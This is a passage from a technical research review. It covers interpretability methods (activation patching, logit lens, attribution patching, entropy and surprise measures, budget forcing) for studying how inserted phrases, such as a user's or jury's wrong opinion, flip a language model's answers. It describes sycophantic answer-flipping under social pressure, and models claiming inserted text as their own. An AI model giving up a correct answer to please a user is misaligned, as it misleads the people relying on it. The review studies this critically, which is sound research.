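They also used the logit lens to find an onset layer, the earliest layer from which the wrong answer stays ahead of the correct one for at least three layers. The onset layer was 17 for the unanimous jury. There was none for a single user asserting the wrong answer, although that assertion flipped 44% of answers. Across their 12 main conditions, all six with flip rates above 75% had an onset layer, and all six with rates of 45.5% or less had none. Averaging over questions would produce this pattern, because the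 average favours the wrong answer only if the phrase flips most of the answers. The missing onset layer is therefore not evidence that the single user's assertion worked differently. But the main patching results concern the jury, and applying them to a short opinion like the professor's is an extrapolation.

### Agreement on depth and mechanism

All three studies examined Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so their layer numbers are comparable, apart from possible differences of one in how they count.

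| Study | Inserted text | Change | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | User's opinion | Opinion reaches the last position | from about 12 |
| Kumarappan and Mujoo | Jury's arguments | Patching starts to restore the answer | 14 to 18 |
| Chen and colleagues | User's opinion | Logit lens shows the wrong answer | from 17 |
| Kumarappan and Mujoo | Jury's arguments | Logit lens shows the wrong answer | from 17 |
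| Wang and colleagues | User's opinion | Lens scores depart from the clean run | 16 to 19 |

The studies largely agree that information from the phrase reaches the last position a little before the middle of the network, and that the wrong answer becomes visible just after the middle. Kumarappan and Mujoo interpret Wang and colleagues' late-layer result as a sign that a user's opinion acts later than a jury's arguments. This is unlikely, because Chen and colleagues also studied a user's opinion and found its effect from layer 12. It is more likely that Wang and colleagues found a late effect because they patched only at the end. There is less evidence for other models, though both of the other studies found similar depths in Mistral-7B-Instruct.

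The two studies that patched components agree that attention carries the effect, but they describe the result differently. Kumarappan and Mujoo argue that pressure mainly suppresses features of normal reasoning rather than activating a separate mechanism for agreeing. They reset sparse-autoencoder features at layer 19 to their average clean values. Resetting features the jury had weakened lowered the wrong answer's probability by 15.6 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for features it had strengthened. Resetting both kinds lowered it by 21.9 points but raised the correct answer's probability by only 3.5, with the rest going to the other two wrong options. Suppressing those features therefore explains only a small part of why the model lost the correct answer. Opinion heads could still cause the suppression, because they come before layer 19.

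Both studies also examined whether instruction tuning (the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant) creates the effect. Kumarappan and Mujoo compared raw and tuned models from four families under three kinds of pressure, and the raw model flipped at least as often in 10 of the 12 comparisons. Chen and colleagues found that seven of the ten strongest opinion heads in the tuned Llama model were already among the ten strongest in the raw model. Tuning more than doubled the average restoration score of the ten heads, from 0.051 to 0.116, while retrieval heads hardly changed. This increase is consistent with the flip rates because a restoration score measures a share of the phrase's effect. The scores can double if the effect becomes concentrated in these heads, even if the effect itself does not grow.

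### Learned prefixes

*Logical Judgments Under Pressure* applies patching to soft prefixes. A soft prefix is a short run of vectors that the experimenter puts where the vectors of the first tokens would normally go. Training adjusts these vectors, and nothing else in the model, until the model gives a chosen answer. The trained vectors need not correspond to any readable text.

Chen trained prefixes to change correct judgments about syllogisms, for example from "valid" to "invalid". No extra premise can make a valid argument invalid, so the prefix could not justify the change even if the model treated it as information. The professor's sentence is harder to interpret because it may be real evidence. In Gemma 4 31B, prefixes flipped 54 to 56% of the targeted answers when the wording or the prompt was new, while random vectors of the same size flipped fewer than 1%.

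Chen then copied activations from the run without a prefix into three sets of positions at the last layer tested before the final one. The scores are averages over several answer changes.

| Model | Layer | All prompt tokens | Answer token only | Syllogism tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 of 40 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 of 36 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53 of 60 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

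For the 24 Gemma cases in which strong prefixes changed "valid" to "invalid", restoring all prompt tokens scored 0.786, while restoring only the answer token (the last token before the answer) scored 0.012. The simplest interpretation is that the effect was spread over many positions and could reach the answer token again from them after the patch. It may instead have been concentrated in a part of the prompt that Chen did not patch separately, such as the answer instructions.

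The contrast with written opinions is large. In Llama, 97% of the jury's effect had reached the last position by layer 18 of 32, while in Gemma almost none of the prefix's effect was fixed there by layer 53 of 60. The models and tasks also differ, so we can't attribute the contrast to the prefixes alone. Still, patching only the last position would have missed nearly all of the effect in two of these three models. Chen left out the final layer because patching the answer token there is close to reading off the original output. The layer-32 result in Llama has this weakness.

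### Choice of measure and source run

The same patch can score differently on different measures. For example, a two-option question might have an answer gap of 6 in the clean run, −2 in the inserted run and 2 after patching. R calculated from the gap is 0.5. The corresponding probabilities of the correct answer are 0.998, 0.119 and 0.881, which give an R of 0.87. The patch counts as a complete success when measured by flips. Probabilities hardly change once one answer is far ahead, so they can make a partial restoration look nearly complete. Chen and colleagues used the gap, and Kumarappan and Mujoo used the probability, so the steepness of their curves can't be compared directly.

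Resetting the sparse-autoencoder features mostly moved probability to other wrong answers. The gap covers only two options, so on its own it would have overstated the benefit of the reset. Reporting the probabilities of all the options as well avoids this problem.

The source run determines which difference a patch removes. A patch from the clean run removes all the effects of the phrase together, so it has the same weakness as a comparison without control phrases. Kumarappan and Mujoo also copied activations between two versions of the jury, using 50 questions. The probability of the correct answer averaged 0.176 with a unanimous jury and 0.842 when one of the three members argued for the correct answer. At layers 14 to 18, copying from the divided jury into the unanimous one raised the probability to 0.599, and copying the other way lowered it to 0.595. A patch from the run without a jury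 into the unanimous one raised it to about 0.75. Because both juries have three members, the changes produced by patching between them are better evidence of the effect of unanimity than the change produced by the patch from the clean run. For the professor's sentence, the equivalent source would be a run with a control phrase that only names option (B).

### Errors in gradient estimates

Patching each of Llama's 1,024 heads takes 1,024 runs per question. Attribution patching replaces them with one estimate for every head from a single backward pass, the computation that finds how the output would respond to a tiny change in each activation. Multiplying that rate of change by the actual difference between the runs gives the estimated effect:

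estimated effect = gradient × (new activation − old activation)

The estimate is exact only if the output changes linearly with the activation. Suppose the output is the square of an activation that the patch moves from 1 to 2. The true change is 4 − 1 = 3, but the gradient at 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 1 = 2. Adding half the second derivative times the squared difference, ½ × 2 × 1² = 1, gives the correct answer in this case.

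Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured these errors in real models. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the average error for the five components with the largest true effects was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. In GPT-2, the gradient estimate made one head's effect look 4.4 times too small and ranked the head 27th, while full patching ranked it 7th. A researcher who kept only the top 20 heads by the gradient estimate would have dropped it.

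They propose the curvature correction from the example above, computed through the rest of the network. A version that needs more compute divides the patch into five small steps and corrects each one.

| Model and task | Gradient estimate | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, choosing a name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
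| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling a fact | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, recalling a fact | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

The correction works well for some tasks but barely helps with factual recall, the one most like the questions used in opinion studies. One step can even make the estimate worse if the activations differ too much between the runs. Zhang and Wang's main tests changed single tokens. An inserted sentence may move activations further, and the leading error grows with the square of that distance, so there is little reason to trust uncorrected estimates for inserted sentences.

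Gradient estimates are still useful for choosing which heads to patch in full. Zhang and Wang also offer a reliability score, the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the estimate. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the components with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. For a short list of candidates, full patching is the safer check.

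### Backup components and changed pathways

When researchers knock out a head, other components can take over its function, so the answer may hardly change even if the model normally relies on that head. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, cite earlier work that found such backup components. Knocking out heads in growing groups, as Chen and colleagues did, reduces this risk because a group may include the backups. Patching from the inserted run into the clean run also helps, since it tests what the changed head can do rather than whether the model can work without it.

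Kang and colleagues found a more troublesome kind of compensation in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, when it adds three-digit numbers in writing. For 111 + 435, its reasoning contains "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541". They changed the second 511 to 611. If the model calculates from the written number, it should now write 641. Across the steps they tested, it gave the answer that followed from the altered number only 39.3% of the time on average.

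When Kang and colleagues patched the internal activations for one of these written steps instead of changing its text, the outcome depended on the layer. Patches in layers 5 to 19 mostly produced the altered sum, while earlier and later ones mostly left the original. This complicates the apparent evidence that the written steps often do not matter. Late patches probably fail because the model has already read the number by then. The failure of early patches is more surprising. Kang and colleagues suggest that the early layers detect the inconsistency and the model then relies on other information, whereas a patch in the middle layers comes too late for this adjustment.

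Kang and colleagues tested whether the model avoids the altered number by attending elsewhere. They recorded attention weights on 20 other problems and imposed them on the altered ones. If the model does avoid the number this way, weights from unaltered problems should make it use the number again. Weights from altered problems served as a control, because imposing any fixed pattern can disturb the model. They report that fixing attention, like changing the layer, could move the model onto a different pathway. A low score from a single intervention is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores an activation in ordinary use.

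It is unclear how far this applies to inserted opinions. In the addition problems, the correct 511 was still in the text immediately before the altered number, so the model had an obvious contradiction to detect. A professor's opinion creates no such contradiction within the prompt. Patching could create one, because the last position gets its state from a run without the professor while the rest of the prompt still contains the opinion. Researchers could test this by copying the last position's state from another question that includes the same endorsement of (B). That patch also creates a mismatch but keeps the opinion, so if it restored the original answer about as often as the patch from the run without the professor, the disturbance from patching would be the likely cause.

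## Does a model process an inserted phrase as it processes its own words?

Patching can disturb a model by combining activations that would not normally occur together. Inserting a phrase can cause a similar problem if the model would almost never have written it at that point in its reply or reasoning. Part of any measured change in activations may then come from the unexpected wording rather than the phrase's meaning.

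Identical tokens in identical positions produce the same activations, apart from rounding error, whether the model sampled them or an experimenter inserted them, because the model has no record of who chose each token. Any difference between processing its own words and processing inserted ones therefore comes from which words appear in which contexts. Text is called on-policy if the model wrote it or plausibly would have written it at that point.

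How similarly a model processes an inserted phrase and its own words is a matter of degree, and a token's surprise measures it. Surprise is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the token before reading it. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69 nats, and one with a probability of 0.001 has a surprise of 6.9 nats.

### Entropy on a model's own text

Entropy measures how uncertain the model's next prediction is. It is the average surprise of a token drawn from the model's own distribution:

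H = −Σ p × ln p

Entropy is zero when one token is certain and ln 4 = 1.39 nats when four tokens are equally probable. In the professor example, the entropy over the four options is 0.87 nats in the clean run and 1.01 nats in the inserted run.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured entropy while models read existing text. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct read answers that it and four other chat models had written to 20 questions, such as "How do vaccines work?" The answers appeared in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn or without any chat markers. Llama's entropy was lowest on its own answers in all three formats, and the gap was largest in the assistant's turn.

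To check whether Llama's answers were easier for any model to predict, G. and Lindsey had each of the five models read the answers of all five. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If Llama's answers had been the easiest for every model, the other four would have had their lowest entropy on Llama's answers.

The advantage for a model's own text was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. The size classes contain different model families with different training, so size may not be the only cause. The same study found a much larger gap between Llama's chat replies (median entropy 0.02 nats) and web text (1.74 nats), but these also differ in format and kind of text. The figures for answers to the same questions are a better guide to how much foreign wording alone might matter.

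The advantage also depends on post-training (instruction tuning and any later stages). The open model OLMo-3-32B has published checkpoints from each stage: supervised fine-tuning on example replies, then training on preferences between replies, and finally reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The table compares the model's entropy on its own text with its average entropy on other models' text.

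| Last training stage | In the assistant's turn | In the other formats |
|---|---|---|
| Raw model | No clear gap | No clear gap |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Lower | Higher |
| Preference training | Lower | Lower |
| Reinforcement learning | Lower, with a wider gap | Lower, with a wider gap |

The effect can arise without training the model on its own output, since the first two stages of post-training do not require it. In experiments, the same inserted phrase may therefore have a different effect in the user's turn than in the assistant's, and in a base model than in its tuned version.

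Llama's entropy also depended on the persona in the system prompt. It was higher when Llama wrote under one persona and read under another than when the two matched, and lowest when both were the default assistant. A model's saved replies therefore become somewhat off-policy when an experimenter reuses them under a new system prompt.

Higher entropy can shrink an answer gap without favouring any option. Suppose an off-policy sentence halves every difference between the log-probabilities of the four options in the professor example. The clean probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05 become about 0.48, 0.26, 0.13 and 0.13. Entropy rises by 0.36 nats, and the gap between A and B falls from 1.25 to 0.63. This flattening can't make B more probable than A, and it raises C and D, which stayed at 0.05 in the inserted run. It therefore doesn't explain the flip in that example, but it could explain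 a smaller average answer gap in a study that reports only that average.

### Whether activations differ too

Entropy is a property of the output, so G. and Lindsey also looked for activations related to it. They grouped Llama's layer-21 activations by ranges of a quantity, such as the surprise of the latest token or the entropy of the next prediction, and averaged each group. For each quantity, the averages formed an ordered curve.

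They then compared these curves for Llama reading two sets of conversations in the same chat format, one with Llama's own assistant turns and the other with turns from Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. The curves from the two sets ran in nearly perpendicular directions. This is the most direct evidence that off-policy text changes how a model represents what it reads. It doesn't completely isolate the effect of authorship, because a 3-billion-parameter model probably writes worse replies as well as different ones.

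The result also affects measurements by projection. A direction built from other models' text may be nearly perpendicular to the direction that represents the same property in the model's own text. If a researcher used it to compare an inserted sentence with the surrounding on-policy text, the projections could differ because of the choice of direction, even if the property were equally strong in both.

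### Input surprise as a cause of entropy

One explanation for the lower entropy is that unsurprising input makes the model more confident. G. and Lindsey tested this by keeping a text fixed and appending one token at a time from 20 different ranks of the model's predictions, from the most probable to much less probable ones. They then recorded the entropy of the next prediction. If H is the entropy before the token, S its surprise and ΔH the change in entropy, the results roughly followed

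ΔH/H = a × (S − H)/H + β

The term (S − H)/H is the excess surprise, meaning how much more surprising the token was than the model's own uncertainty implied. With an entropy of 2 nats and a surprise of 3, the excess is 0.5. If a were 0.3 and β were zero, entropy would rise by 15% to 2.3 nats. If β were −0.4, it would fall by 25% to 1.5 nats even though the token was more surprising than expected. (These values of a and β are invented.)

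The sensitivity a was similar for chat prompts and web text, and for the raw and tuned models. The constant β was near zero for web text but strongly negative for the tuned model in chat format. But the chat test covered only the first token of a reply. The first word often determines how the rest of the sentence goes, so part of the drop in β may be specific to that position.

G. and Lindsey tested for causation by shifting Llama's activations along the curve for surprise. The output's entropy rose with shifts towards high surprise and fell with shifts towards low surprise, by roughly as much as the difference in surprise between the points. Although the model's uncertainty could be read from its activations, shifting them along the curve for entropy had almost no effect on it. Across a range of 0.93 nats, the output's entropy changed by only 0.04 nats on chat text and 0.06 on web text.

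The two interventions covered different layers (0 to 39 for surprise and 4 to 20 for entropy), so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. G. and Lindsey also don't claim to have found the whole mechanism, and it is unknown how much of the advantage for a model's own text comes from surprise. Still, the experiment shows that an inserted phrase can change later predictions by being unexpected, regardless of its content.

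### Openings on an unexpected topic

A phrase that a model wrote in response to one prompt can be off-policy after another. Asked to "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", tuned Llama chose the same food much more consistently over 50 attempts than the raw model did. G. and Lindsey then started a reply to this open-ended prompt with "Haggis is", which the tuned model had written when asked to describe haggis. They compared the rest of this reply with the rest of the reply to the haggis request.

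In all eight domains tested, the tuned model's entropy was higher when the opening followed the open-ended prompt. (One sentence in the paper says the opposite, but its figure, abstract and discussion agree on this direction.) The raw model showed the reverse, perhaps because the opening named a topic and so narrowed a reply that could have been about anything. The comparison changes the prompt as well as how well the opening fits it, but the raw model's reversal makes it unlikely that the specific prompt simply leads to more predictable text.

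To be on-policy, an inserted sentence therefore has to suit what the model was about to write at that point, even if its wording comes from the model's own replies. For example, "The professor chose (B)" might be quite natural in a reply to a prompt containing the professor's opinion but very surprising in a reply to the clean prompt.

### Whether models can report an insertion

The entropy signal is implicit, in that the model's predictions change without any statement about where the text came from. Whether a model can report that somebody inserted text into its reply is a separate question.

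In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used questions about harmless preferences, such as whether a model prefers indie or blockbuster games. They inserted text that argued against the model's usual choice into its reasoning, its answer or an earlier turn, then asked the model whether any of its previous text had been inserted. Claude Opus 4.5 reported 9 to 35% of the insertions and never reported one in untampered text. Its balanced accuracy was therefore 55 to 68%, where guessing gives 50%. With the most effective prompting they tried, it reported 95% of insertions into its reasoning, so the low rates partly reflect how they asked.

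Detection accuracy was also almost unrelated to how often a model returned to its original preference, with a correlation of 0.08 across models and conditions. Claude Opus 4.5 often abandoned the inserted position while claiming that it had written the text itself. In tests on longer transcripts, some apparent detections came from hidden formatting tags that the software had left in messages, and removing the tags changed the detection rates substantially.

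Open reasoning models did less well in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026). Four models judged whether somebody had changed a chain of thought, which was true in half of the cases. Their accuracy was usually only a little above 50% when the prompt warned them about possible changes, and no better than chance without the warning. They detected changes to another model's reasoning about as well as changes to their own.

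When told that someone had inserted an irrelevant step, the models found it in 42.5 to 89.5% of cases on one set of questions. They located a deleted or paraphrased step in under 10% of cases. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models detect oddities in the reasoning but don't recognise their own style. If a model doesn't report an inserted phrase, that is therefore weak evidence that it processed the phrase like its own text.

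G. and Lindsey found evidence that the two kinds of signal use different mechanisms. They asked Llama to answer a question and then report whether the start of its answer had been inserted. When "Haggis is" followed an open-ended prompt about food, Llama usually said yes. They then replaced the cached keys and values at the user's tokens with those from a request to describe haggis. In the five domains where Llama had reliably reported short insertions, the probability of reporting one fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four domains and to 0.16 in the fifth. When Llama had answered the open-ended prompt freely, the same replacement made it falsely report an insertion in all eight domains for at least one timing of the replacement.

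The patch worked even when applied only after the whole answer, just before the model began its analysis, so the comparison behind the report seems to happen when the model begins that analysis. The patch's change to each attention output was also split into a part along the directions for surprise and entropy and a remainder. Adding only the first part left the report unchanged, while adding only the remainder reproduced the patch's full effect on the report.

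G. and Lindsey interpret the patched information as the model's stored intention. A simpler explanation is that the patched information contains the question. With the cache from the haggis request, later tokens attend to a conversation in which the user asked about haggis, so an answer about haggis now fits. Both explanations support the separation from surprise, but the simpler one doesn't require the model to have stored an intention.

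### Forcing a model to write "Wait"

This matters in practice because reasoning models often write "Wait" before checking or revising a step, and researchers also insert the word to prolong reasoning. Muennighoff and colleagues introduced this method, called budget forcing, in early 2025. When the model produces the marker that ends its reasoning, a program removes the marker, appends "Wait" and lets the model continue. *Budget Internalization* (2026) still uses this method, with Qwen3.5-4B.

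Results vary when a program forces a model to continue. In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), one trained model kept its advantage over two alternatives when forced to continue two, four or six times, but its performance dipped at eight. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) reports longer reasoning and lower accuracy, and suggests that the extra prompt leads a model that already checks its work to second-guess a good solution.

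Models often don't need the word "Wait". In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) prevented several models from writing "Wait" and similar words. On one set of competition problems, QwQ-32B's reasoning became 31% shorter and its accuracy changed from 66.7% to 68.0%. Some of the benefit of a forced "Wait" may therefore come from removing the marker that ends the reasoning, which lets the model reason for longer whatever word comes next.

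### What precedes a self-written "Wait"

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, examined the activations just before DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B wrote "wait". They trained a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder, on activations from both this model and its base version. They estimated how much each of the crosscoder's 32,768 features raised or lowered the probability of "wait", and kept the 50 that raised it most and the 50 that lowered it most.

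Adding some of these features to the model's activations changed the kind of reasoning that followed. One made the model return to its initial approach, another made it express uncertainty, and a third made it recall loosely related facts. Several moved it towards a final answer when added and towards further reasoning when subtracted. Some features that suppressed "wait" were active at the end of a chain of thought. The list of features is less certain than the general finding that the preceding state affects what comes next, because the detailed tests used a single prompt and the ranking relied on gradient estimates.

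The word "wait" also has at least two roles. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) stopped reasoning traces at successive points and measured the probability of the correct answer, which often jumped suddenly. They call a "wait" before the jump a "rethink" because it usually extends or revises the reasoning, and a "wait" after the jump a "recall" because it usually checks an answer the model has already reached.

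A rethink "wait" was about four times as likely to precede a large rise in the answer's probability in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B as in a model trained on only about 1,000 reasoning examples. Hwang and colleagues suggest that budget forcing adds more "wait" tokens until there are enough to trigger such a rise, but they didn't test this, and they describe their analysis as correlational.

A model's activations before a forced "Wait" may differ from those before a "Wait" it writes itself. This is an inference, because none of these studies compared the two. A difference is especially plausible in budget forcing, which inserts the word where the model was about to stop. Features that favour a conclusion are probably active at that point, and inserting "Wait" cannot change the activations before it. If the model has already found the correct answer, the forced word also comes where recall would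 normally occur, even if the experimenter wanted the model to rethink its answer.

Other evidence shows that the word's surprise can vary widely. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked at the 100 responses in which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B used "wait" most, and found that the model gave the word an average probability of 0.88 where it wrote it. That is a surprise of only 0.13 nats, though responses chosen for frequent use of the word are likely to give it a high probability. When they inserted one "wait" into responses that had none, the word's probability at the next 20 positions rose a hundredfold, though it could still be small if it started very small. They don't claim that the inserted and self-written words work alike.

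Some models hardly use the word "Wait". In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced its use mainly to the training data. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning from a base model that didn't use the word, wrote it four times in about 2.4 million tokens. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which was trained on examples of reasoning, wrote it about three times per thousand tokens. Forcing "Wait" into both models' reasoning would therefore insert a word that the first almost never writes and the second writes routinely.

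### Matching phrases on surprise

The simplest control is a second phrase that is equally improbable under the model but lacks the meaning under study. Suppose "Wait" has a probability of 0.0005 at the insertion point, a surprisal of 7.6 nats. A suitable control would be a word with a similar probability there that expresses no doubt, perhaps "Also". If both words changed the activations equally, the change would not be evidence of an effect specific to doubt.

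For a longer phrase, the experimenter can add up the surprise of each token, calculated from the text before it. Two phrases can have the same total but different token surprises, such as 10, 1 and 1 nats in one and 1, 1 and 10 in the other. The representation that G. and Lindsey tested tracks the latest token, so matching the values token by token is better, especially near the end. The probabilities must come from the model under test. This control is used alongside the earlier ones for length and position.

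Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, asked four models to state their confidence after each step of a maths solution. At the first wrong step, their average confidence was at least 95%. Replacing the stated confidence at that step with 10% raised the share of solutions corrected by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points, compared with replacing it with 95%. Inserting doubt at correct steps lowered the share of problems solved by up to 22.8 points.

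The two values had the same format, but 10% was probably far more surprising because the models rarely reported low confidence. The effect could therefore come from doubt, surprise or both. Testing an equally improbable way of writing 95% would help separate doubt from surprise.

The alternative is to take the phrase from the model's own samples. The experimenter generates many continuations from the insertion point and compares those that begin with the desired kind of statement with the rest. Both groups are then on-policy, which is an advantage because Macar and colleagues found that off-policy edits to reasoning tend to have small and unstable effects. If 2% of continuations qualify, 1,000 samples provide about 20. Sampling is feasible for "Wait" in a model that uses it often, but hardly for the professor's sentence, where matching on surprise is more practical. Only matching suits a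 phrase in the user's turn, which the model doesn't normally write.

Sampling could also test the inference about forced "Wait". An experimenter could insert the word where the model gives it a high probability and where the model gives it almost none, with a surprise-matched control word at each point. Passages from Kou and colleagues could supply such points. After reinforcement learning, a version of OLMo-3-7B wrote "wait" within two sentences of 73.7% of passages containing an inserted arithmetic error and 25.4% of correct passages. The passages with errors also give the model something to correct, so the experimenter should compare high- and low-probability points within each group.

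## How does the effect develop as generation continues?

A model may write thousands of tokens after an inserted phrase, so the phrase's effect on the next few activations can differ greatly from its effect on the answer. The difference in activations between paired runs can develop in three ways. The numbers below are invented examples of the difference vector's relative length in one late layer.

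| Course | 1 token after the phrase | 20 tokens after | 100 tokens after | Words in the two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fades | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.01 | Same |
| Persists | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.12 | Same |
| Grows | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.90 | Different from token 60 |

A difference that has faded can return, because the phrase's keys and values stay in the KV cache and any later token can attend to them. The professor's opinion might hardly affect the activations while the model lists facts about temple mounds, then affect them again when it compares the options.

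An inserted phrase can keep altering the activations for a long time without changing the output. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the output changes only when the phrase shifts the probabilities enough for another token to overtake it. Suppose the phrase raises or lowers the top token's lead in log probability over the second most probable token by 0.2 nats, at random, and the lead is smaller than that at 4% of positions. The top token would then change at about 2% of positions, and the first different token would appear after about 50 tokens on average.

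If the program samples tokens instead, even two clean runs soon diverge by chance. Using the same random numbers for both runs prevents most of this divergence. Suppose two words have probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 in one run and 0.68 and 0.32 in the other. Independent draws produce different words 43% of the time. If the program uses the same random number between 0 and 1 for both runs, and picks the first word whenever the number is below that word's probability in that run, the words differ only 2% of the time.

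### Plotting the difference by layer and token

A map with layers on one axis and generated tokens on the other shows the relative length of the difference vector for each layer and token. Reading along one layer shows how the difference changes as the reply grows, and reading along one token shows how it changes through the network. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, call these horizontal and vertical trajectories. When they added a small random vector to a token's embedding, the difference grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle of the network and shrank again in the last layers. A map of the final layer alone could therefore understate the difference in earlier layers.

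The map needs a mark at the first token where the words differ. Before that token, each cell compares the same word in two contexts, but from there on a cell might compare "Mississippian" with "professor", whose activations would be far apart even within a single run. The distance also soon reaches the level typical of any two unrelated words and stops rising, so it can't distinguish two replies that reach the same conclusion in different words from two that reach opposite conclusions.

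### Comparing runs after the words differ

Teacher forcing keeps every cell comparable but measures only the inserted phrase's direct effect. It can show whether a difference in activations fades or persists, but not whether the difference grows because the phrase changed the words the model generates.

Comparing sentences keeps the model's own words. A separate embedding model turns each sentence into a vector, and the researcher compares the two sequences of vectors. Dynamic time warping, one of several distances that Jaca and colleagues use, allows one sentence to match several in the other reply. With c(i, j) as the distance between sentence i of one reply and sentence j of the other, the total cost up to that pair is

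T(i, j) = c(i, j) + min[T(i − 1, j), T(i, j − 1), T(i − 1, j − 1)]

If one reply has sentences with values 0, 1 and 2 and the other has 0, 0, 1 and 2, this cost is zero, because the first reply's opening sentence can match both zeros in the second. Comparing sentences by position would give distances of 0, 1 and 1 and leave one sentence unmatched. However, sentence embeddings describe the text, not the model's activations, and they may place "so the answer is (A)" very close to "so the answer is (B)".

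The third option is to generate many continuations of each text and compare the two distributions. Activations from different samples are easier to compare at a shared event, such as the token just before the final letter, than at a fixed position such as token 200. Comparing two random halves of the clean samples gives a baseline for how much two groups differ by chance.

### Perturbations that stay latent

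Jaca and colleagues followed small changes through free generation in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They changed the prompt's embeddings by adding random vectors with a total length of 0.00025 to 0.0005, rather than inserting a phrase. The model then wrote its reply by greedy decoding.

In about 90% of the pairs, the two runs began with identical words. During that stretch, the perturbation was detectable only in the activations, and the distance between them sometimes shrank. Then one token differed, and the runs separated quickly until the distance stopped rising. The number of tokens before the first difference varied widely. The separation looked more gradual with sentence embeddings, partly because averaging over 16 tokens turns a jump at one token into a ramp 16 tokens long.

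The title's claim of chaos is less well supported than this description. Chaotic systems amplify small differences exponentially, but Jaca and colleagues report that exponential curves generally fitted their data poorly because the growth came in jumps. The results on generated text also come from a single small model.

Jaca and colleagues then restricted how far back each token could attend. With a window of one token, each token attends only to itself, and the runs never diverged. With very short windows the runs diverged almost at once, while intermediate windows often prevented divergence. With long windows the runs diverged again, but later. They attribute the lack of divergence to the perturbed prompt leaving the window after the runs have filled it with identical words. Unless the program recomputes the whole window at each step, some of the prompt's influence should remain, because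 tokens that attended to it earlier keep that influence in their keys and values.

Inserted phrases also have a latent phase, so a phrase may change the 51st token after it even if the first 50 match the clean run. The timing found with these vectors can't be assumed for phrases, because a ten-token phrase changes the input far more than the vectors do, and its meaning affects some later words much more than others. The stable cases shouldn't occur in an ordinary model with full attention, because the phrase never leaves the model's window.

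### Runs that fork at the first word

*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) studied runs that share the same prompt and differ only through random sampling. Qwen2.5-1.5B completed each of 61 prompts 20 times. For 27 prompts, it produced at least two correct and two false completions. It completed "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" sometimes with Naypyidaw, the right answer, and sometimes with Yangon.

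Before the first generated token, the correct and false runs have identical predictions because they have identical input. One step later, the KL divergence between the groups exceeded 0.5 nats for 23 of the 25 prompts analysed. This sudden divergence, which Akarlar describes as immediate commitment to a trajectory, is largely a consequence of the sampled word. By that step the groups often have different words in their context, such as the names of two cities, and different words normally lead to different predictions.

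Akarlar also plotted the separation between the groups by layer and step, measured as the distance between the group averages divided by a pooled standard deviation. This score passed 50 in every layer by the fifth step. Noise inflates the score because the distance adds up noise from all 1,536 coordinates. If the standard deviation is that of a typical coordinate, two groups of six runs with no real difference would score about √(1,536 × 2/6) = 23.

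The study's main causal evidence comes from patching. At the step after the first token, Akarlar replaced one layer's activation in a false run with the same layer's activation from a correct run, or did the reverse, and then let the model continue.

| | False run made correct | Correct run made false |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rate in any layer | 33.3% (layer 24) | 87.5% (layer 20) |
| Average over 28 layers | 16.0% | 68.5% |
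| Rate without a patch | 10.4% | Not measured |

Akarlar concludes that a false trajectory is easy to enter and hard to leave. The missing baseline weakens this conclusion. When the model answered the prompts again, 10.4% of its answers were correct, so up to 89.6% could have been false. The corruption rate of 54 to 88% might therefore be close to the rate without any patch.

The two peaks are also unreliable, because each is based on 24 trials and is the highest result from 28 layers. If every layer had a true correction rate of 16%, at least one would reach 33.3% by chance about 55% of the time. The same calculation for corruption gives 58%. Different parts of the paper also report different correction rates for patching layer 20 in the first step after the fork, namely 12.5%, 20.8%, 29.2% and 33.3%. The main evidence that a sustained intervention works better is that patching four steps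 in a row instead of one raised correction from 12.5% to 33.3%, but the results for the single patch span the same range. Akarlar calls the layer results exploratory and recommends at least 100 trials per condition.

The first word that differs between two continuations can account for much of the later difference in activations, so experiments with inserted phrases should record where that word occurs and compare activations before and after it separately. A study that patches later tokens also needs unpatched continuations in both directions. One preliminary result suggests that internal changes can be short-lived. When Akarlar removed a direction associated with false answers from the residual stream, the model rebuilt the signal in later layers within two or three steps.

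### Sentences inserted into reasoning

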